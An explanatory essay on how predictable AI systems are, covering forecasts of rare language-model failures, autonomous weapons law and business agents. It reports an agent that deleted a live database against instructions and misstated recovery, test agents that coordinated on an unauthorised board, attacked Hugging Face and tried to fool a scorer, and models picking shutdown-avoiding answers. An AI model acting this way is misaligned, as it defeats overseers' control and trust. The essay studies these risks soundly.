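A pass-or-fail test does not show how close the system came to failing. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, a single trial will almost certainly record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query draws a specified unwanted behaviour from the model. For the request above, that probability is 0.001.

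1. Collect a sample of test queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive words gives p directly. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
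4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line through the ten points: ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n reaches. There S is 1/n, so the score is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

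The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores.

On this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p, the worst query's elicitation probability, by the same factor. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again to 2.67 for 10,000 queries, and to 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than once in 10,000 attempts.

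### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two groups of behaviours in Claude models from 2024. In the first, the model gave out dangerous chemical or biological information. In the second, it chose the multiple-choice answer in which an AI sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. They forecast how bad the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be, then checked the forecasts against queries they had held back.

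For dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because most of the probabilities were very small, the average absolute error was still under 0.02.

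A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 0.05 on the multiple-choice questions, where probabilities were higher. It rose to 0.14 when no test query had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error there was 0.17, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce a bad answer more than half the time.

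A service can also fail when each query carries only a small risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these checks covered far fewer queries than the billions a popular chatbot handles. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, since a thousandfold increase is only a modest extension on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked.

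### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers often search for failures instead of sampling ordinary queries, for instance by having another AI write thousands of hostile prompts. A search can find a failure that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, but it doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones if testers search the wrong kinds of prompts.

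Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure from a sample in which failures were deliberately made more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. The estimated rate for the original model is then 100 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 2 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 answers from the original model would have about a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer.

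Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that a single trial per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Errors by the language model that judged the answers could explain some of that rise. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

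The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It also produces many harmful outputs, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that causing severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test. This is a greater concern for an agent with access to real accounts than for text that nobody acts on.

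Newer methods try to avoid using an unsafe copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Forecasts can also guide the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one for writing hostile prompts. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice made a large difference, it was right 79% of the time.

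### Forecasting from one reasoning record

An operator who has received an answer may want to know whether the model would give it again. Repeating the run many times would show this, but that takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a forecaster to estimate how likely a model is to repeat its answer, using the written reasoning from a single run.

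Researchers ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, ten times on each of several thousand questions about facts, logic and mathematics. They then trained a copy of the model to read the question, reasoning and answer from one run and predict how often the other runs had reached the same answer. They trained a second copy to predict how much removing one part of the question, such as a piece of evidence, would reduce the chance of that answer.

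For comparison, they had two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, make the same forecasts from the same records. They also tried simple signals from inside OLMo: the probability it gave to its answer and its attention to each part of the question. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and about 0 if they are guesses.

| Forecaster | Same answer on another run | Effect of removing part of the question |
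|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Signal from inside OLMo | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The trained copy was much better at predicting repeated answers but only slightly better at predicting the effect of a removal. It needed less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power, so an operator could use it to check every answer. But its correlation for repeated answers was only 0.14 on mathematics questions, and on factual questions Claude's was slightly higher than the copy's (0.61 against 0.58). When Levy and colleagues tested forecasters on a type of question left out of their training, the correlations for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on that type raised them to between 0.19 and 0.54.

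This method finds unstable answers, which are not the same as rare failures. Ten runs per question will usually miss an answer that appears once in a thousand runs, so the forecaster has almost no such answers to learn from.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 1,000 questions asked ten times each, and the ten answers to each question always agree. The test then contains only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

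Failures in use are not independent, because every copy of a system runs the same software. Seven Waymo cars drove into one Bay Area lane closure on a single day. When failures cluster like this, a long period without any is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if they were independent, and the worst days bring more failures. Jones and colleagues add that people with harmful aims may adapt their queries to the model, so an attack that works once is likely to be repeated.

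The forecasts also require test queries that resemble real ones, but a small sample can miss rare kinds of query even if testers draw it from the right source. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the 44 contain none, a line fitted to them describes only the ordinary attacks, so its forecast will probably be too low. When the researchers also restricted the test to the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

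They then tried the method on real chatbot users' prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The true probability for the worst prompt was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast at the number of prompts where each model's forecast was least accurate, with no clear trend by model size.

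These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used in any of theirs. In a related analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. More testing can therefore correct underestimates, the more dangerous error, without making the forecast exact.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated release, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. A gentle version of this training cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model otherwise. However, a model can also become easier to forecast by failing more consistently. When a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard improved the forecast but raised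 the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by blocking adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would make all of these forecasts too optimistic.

### Watching the system after release

Jones and colleagues suggest that an operator could keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release, using real queries instead of test queries. The operator could track the highest probability as a warning signal and refit the line to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. They have not tested this, but it would deal with much of the problem of unrepresentative queries. Unlike counting incidents, it would also give a warning before the first failure.

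Counting incidents works only if somebody notices and reports them. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes on US roads go unreported. Drug regulators have the same difficulty and advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Chatbot errors are probably even harder to count, since people often accept a wrong answer as correct and so don't report it.

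Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with safety rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews. A company can similarly release a system in stages, moving to a larger group of users only if nothing goes wrong in the smaller one. This limits the harm from failures that are fairly common. But after n uses without a failure, by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before, the next 10n uses could therefore include up to 30 failures, and this number is the same at every stage. Thirty wrong refunds may be acceptable if they reveal a fault, but a developer can't use this method for a failure that must never happen.

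## Military use: how predictable weapons and decision aids must be

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge an attack's likely effects before they launch it. They also can't accept strikes on hospitals while they look for the faults in a new system, the way a company can accept some wrong refunds.

The principle of distinction allows commanders to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit can't carry out any of these duties.

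### What a commander has to foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, such as the shape of a type of tank or the signal of a radar. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that this person must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. An autonomous weapon need not use AI; a landmine works the same way, with a footstep as the trigger.

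How well anyone can make that judgement depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. In a desert area with ten of each, it would on average strike 9.5 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1% of its strikes would hit civilian trucks. Near a town with ten military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, the same drone would on average strike 9.5 military trucks and ten civilian ones, so more than half of its strikes would hit civilian trucks.

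The situation can also change while the weapon is active. If civilians have a 2% chance of entering an empty area in any given hour, the chance that none will enter over a day is only about 62%. A person's legal status can change within seconds, because the law protects soldiers who surrender. The ICRC doubts that a weapon's sensors could distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

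Any AI system may fail on cases unlike those in its tests, but in war an opponent also looks for those failures and exploits them. An enemy who discovers that a drone ignores trucks loaded with hay will load military trucks with hay. If the developer then widens the target profile to include trucks loaded with hay, the drone becomes a danger to farmers. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Peacetime tests may therefore underestimate the failure rate in war, however many trials the testers run.

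### The Patriot errors of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Patriot's software tracked objects by radar and classified them by rules that engineers had written, without using machine learning. The Tornado's flight path fitted the rules for an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not work. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, had no working link to their headquarters and believed they were under attack, so they fired.

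The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from around the world. Tighter rules based on the threat from Iraq would have been safer. The crew's training had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which produced millions of possible encounters. Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.

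The operators could have stopped the launch against the Tornado, but their main evidence came from the same software that had made the mistake, and the board found that the army had trained them to trust it. Human supervision helps most when the supervisor has another source of information and enough time to use it. Patriot's engineers could find the faulty rule afterwards and tighten it, whereas a neural network that made the same error would contain no written rule to correct.

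### The Red Cross's case for a ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, as well as those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The ICRC bases its legal argument for banning unpredictable weapons on existing law, which prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If users can't foresee what will trigger a weapon, the ICRC argues, activating it is "tantamount to blind firing". The problem is worst for a machine-learning weapon that keeps changing after launch. Parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must check the legality of every new weapon. The ICRC says they must check again whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, which is hardly possible in mid-flight.

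The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. Most armed forces already use such weapons in roughly this way, mainly against missiles, radars and ships, so these limits would restrict them fairly little today. The ICRC argues that bans work best before a weapon is in use, and cites the ban on blinding lasers. With landmines, by contrast, governments tried restrictions in 1980 and 1996 before most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

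The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could adequately anticipate the effects of a drone swarm whose behaviour can only be described by probabilities. This part of its reasoning is less convincing, because artillery shells scatter and commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire them. The better argument is that shells scatter around a point the commander chose, whereas a mistaken drone can strike anywhere it can search. A commander needs to know where errors are likely to occur as well as how many there will be.

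Requiring a system to be explainable also demands more than requiring it to be predictable. A commander could have good test evidence that a torpedo will attack only submarines in a certain stretch of sea without knowing how its software recognises them. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a legal commentary, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The torpedo's process probably should count, as long as conditions stay close to those in the tests. An explanation becomes more valuable when conditions change, because it can help people judge whether the test results still apply.

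### The American case for testing and judgement

The United States relies on testing and human judgement instead of a ban. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). An official quoted by the U.S. Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

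The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09) requires that the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

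According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of the directive listed jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure. It defined an unintended engagement as a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

There are good reasons for such a flexible approach. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. That flexibility lets the same policy cover a ship's gun at sea and a drone over a city. The approach also means judging a weapon by its results. If an opaque system hits fewer civilians than a tired gunner under the same conditions, a ban on opaque systems could lead to more civilian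 deaths.

The approach depends on tests that reveal how a weapon will behave in war. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, doubt that the Pentagon's usual readiness scale shows how an AI system will behave. The scale runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (finished system proven in operation). An AI system could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey propose that decision-makers also require "justified confidence", meaning evidence from many varied and hostile tests. They would then have to judge whether the remaining error rate is tolerable for the mission. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in a system that recommends options but not in one that controls a lethal weapon.

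Testing at this scale is slow, and the White House wanted to move faster. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgement.

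By the rule of three, cutting a test from 3,000 failure-free trials to 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 0.1% to 1%. Using commercial models also makes a military system more likely to face unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military systems built on models from civilian settings may misclassify targets in such conditions.

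The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive.

### How much predictability is enough?

Neither the ICRC's "sufficiently" nor the Pentagon's "appropriate" is defined by a number. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes three things people may want to predict about a military AI system: whether it will perform as well as it did before, what particular actions it will take, and what effects its use will have. The drone that recognises 95% of military trucks could perform exactly as it did in tests, yet its commander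 might be unable to predict which truck it will strike next. Holland Michel argues that how predictable a system should be depends on the mission, the environment and who is relying on it.

Taddeo and colleagues' definition of predictability covers correct results as well as errors. If a drone correctly identified an ammunition truck and destroyed it beside a full school, the strike would count as a success in an accuracy test, but the commander would still have needed to foresee the result.

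Suppose 98% of a drone's strikes in realistic tests hit military vehicles, and nobody can explain the other 2%. The ICRC would probably ban this drone, and would in any case keep it away from civilians. Under the US directive, officials could approve it if they judged the tests realistic and the risk acceptable. Holland Michel's approach might allow it over an empty desert but not over a town. Taddeo and colleagues' definition would also direct attention to the 98%, since some of those strikes could have unwanted effects.

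Judging each use separately fits the evidence best, because the same drone can be fairly safe in one place and disastrous in another. But the armed force that wants to use the weapon usually makes the judgement, often in secret and under pressure. Fixed limits on place, time and target are cruder, but outsiders can check them more easily. They also make prediction simpler, because a commander who uses a drone only where there are no civilians doesn't need to predict which civilian truck it would mistake for a military one.

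### The talks in Geneva

Governments had a chance to agree on such limits in November 2026, at a conference in Geneva on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

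CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names those two countries. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. For now, how predictable an autonomous weapon has to be depends on existing law and each country's policy.

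### Language models as military advisers

Armed forces are also considering language models that recommend what to do, while a person makes the decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes several American projects. One, Thunderforge, aims to draft military plans and test them in simulated wars, with human oversight.

To find out what targets such models would choose, Drinkall adapted an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had studied whether language models escalate simulated crises. In each simulation, one language model controlled six imaginary countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges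 and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall used another prompt to summarise the events of each turn for the next.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions. He counted any strike on a civilian target as a violation of the principle of distinction.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
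|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

Llama struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini did. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance, as could the differences in dual-use strikes. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes.

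Runs of the same model differed widely, which the averages do not show. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, or 27 in 30 simulations, and all 27 occurred in five of them. If the strikes had been scattered at random, about 18 of the 30 simulations would have contained at least one. Llama's 104 civilian strikes were also concentrated, in 20 simulations. Retaliation may explain this clustering, since every country learned what the others had done, but Drinkall did not test this.

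Clustering like this makes short tests misleading. A single simulation with Gemini would have had about a five-in-six chance of showing no civilian strikes, and five simulations would have had about a 40% chance of showing none. Runs with any civilian strikes averaged more than five.

Tests that stop early may also miss the worst behaviour. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, based on three real attacks on similar targets. The average estimate rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

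These results are weak evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend an unlawful attack. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models acted as governments instead of advising people who could reject their suggestions, and Drinkall did not compare them with human players. The labels were fixed in advance, so a strike on a commercial airport counted as a violation even if an enemy air force might have been using it. All three models are now old, and armed forces may use versions with further training. The experiment is better evidence that, in the same situation, models can differ greatly from one another and from one run to the next.

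Drinkall also discusses an easier test, in which researchers give a model an openly unlawful order and record whether it refuses. He argues that refusals are not enough, because harmful choices may emerge only over a series of decisions. A commander's staff could reduce the risk by running the model many times and comparing its plans, but they would still need to check the plans against information that did not come from the model.

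### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed publicly over who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions of autonomy were part of the argument.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might one day be critical to national defence. He argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable.

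The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the models for all lawful purposes. Officials objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

The two sides may have disagreed more about who should decide how the model is used than about the technology. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and can refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. But the supplier doesn't know every mission, and a blanket restriction applies equally to a weapon over the open sea and one over a city. The department answers to elected leaders and can test a model in the conditions where it will be used. The law alone would not settle the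 disagreement, because officials would still have to decide how much reliability "lawful" and "appropriate" use requires.

Tests of civilian agents support Anthropic's factual claim. In the Princeton tests, even GPT-5.5, released after the dispute, completed some airline-booking tasks on one run and failed them on another. Booking flights is very different from choosing targets, and a narrower system built for one kind of target might do much better. But nobody was trying to deceive the agent in those tests, as an enemy would.

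## Economic use: markets, business agents and liability

In business, whether an unpredictable system is worth using depends largely on who checks its output before it takes effect, what the check costs and how much damage an unchecked error can do.

### The price of checking

Suppose processing a supplier's invoice takes $10 of an employee's time, and an AI system gets 90% of invoices right at negligible cost. If the system works as an assistant, the employee checks each draft for $3 and redoes the wrong ones for $10 each. The average cost is $3 + 0.1 × $10 = $4 per invoice, so the assistant saves $6 per invoice even though one draft in ten is wrong.

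If the system pays invoices on its own, the company saves the $3, but each error now costs $50 to fix, which averages 0.1 × $50 = $5 per invoice. If one invoice in 10,000 also leads to a $100,000 payment to a fraudster, that adds 0.0001 × $100,000 = $10 per invoice. The total of $15 is more than the company would spend without AI.

Automation is cheaper than an employee only if fewer than one invoice in 20,000 causes a large loss. A company with 1,000 invoices a year can easily overlook this risk, because it has a 90% chance of getting through the year without such a loss, and its accounts would then show automation costing half as much as an employee. By the rule of three, the company would need 60,000 invoices without a large loss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000.

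The company could also check only the 20% of invoices that look riskiest. How well that works depends on whether anyone can predict the errors. The last two rows of the table compare two equally accurate systems. In one, the riskiest 20% of invoices contain 90% of all errors, large and small. In the other, errors are random, so those invoices contain only 20% of them.

| Arrangement | Checking | Ordinary errors | Large losses | Total per invoice |
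|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee without AI | – | – | – | $10.00 |
| AI drafts, employee checks all | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| AI acts alone | $0 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Employee checks a fifth, predictable errors | $0.60 | $1.40 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Employee checks a fifth, random errors | $0.60 | $4.20 | $8.00 | $12.80 |

These figures assume that employees notice every error in the invoices they check. An employee who checked every draft but missed half the errors would raise the assistant's cost from $4 to $11, making it worse than using no AI. This is a realistic danger because people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments often accepted wrong answers as correct. An assistant also saves nothing if checking costs $9 or more, as it might for a legal argument that takes almost as long to verify as to write.

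### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent's messages wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating the databases that its agents work on from live ones.

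Lemkin's instruction left the agent able to delete the data, so it wasn't the kind of check described in the invoice example. Separating the databases removes that ability, and this works even if nobody can predict when an agent will ignore an instruction.

A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted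 that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to go outside the test environment.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and had already found another way to produce the answers. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check. An engineer who knew how the scoring worked would therefore have had little reason to expect this behaviour.

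METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records, and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, though METR reports that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised the narrow scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

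### What people had and had not foreseen

Researchers have long known that models sometimes find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI had more specific warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents began leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity and unauthorised internet access late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a similar evaluation, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. Two days later it resumed cybersecurity tests, which led to the attack.

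OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), a specialist, describes five things she had got wrong before she joined METR's investigation of the attack. She had assumed, for example, that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal answers. She had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help others.

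Better use of existing information might have shown where trouble was likely. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An assessor that checked only whether a task had ever been solved could have picked out most of the agents that needed watching, although it would not have predicted what they would do.

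The test conditions also differed from those customers encounter. In an evaluation it created after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A business that gives agents its own instructions and tools would need to measure the rate again.

### Identical systems and shared mistakes

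Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices, so when one makes a mistake, hundreds may make it too.

Suppose 100 investment firms each use a trading agent that has a 1% chance of selling shares by mistake on any given day. On average, one firm a day will do so. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more firms sell by mistake on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the agents are identical and receive the same information, all 100 firms sell by mistake on an average of one day in 100, and none do on the other days.

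Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. If n agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, the variance of the number that fail on the same day is:

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 100 firms, the standard deviation of daily failures is about 1 when the correlation ρ is 0, 3.3 when it is 0.1 and 10 when it is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes bad days much worse, although the average stays at one failure a day. Testing one firm's agent would reveal its 1% failure rate but not how its failures correlate with those of the other agents.

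Systems can also fail together because they react to one another. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, a US fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators later reconstructed what happened:

1. The program aimed to sell at a pace equal to 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price.
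2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared.
4. Prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points from the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in that market. US prosecutors later also blamed a British trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. The trading programs were conventional software, and the fund's program did what its written rule required. Testing it alone would have revealed no malfunction, because the danger came from how other programs responded.

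### What central banks fear from AI agents

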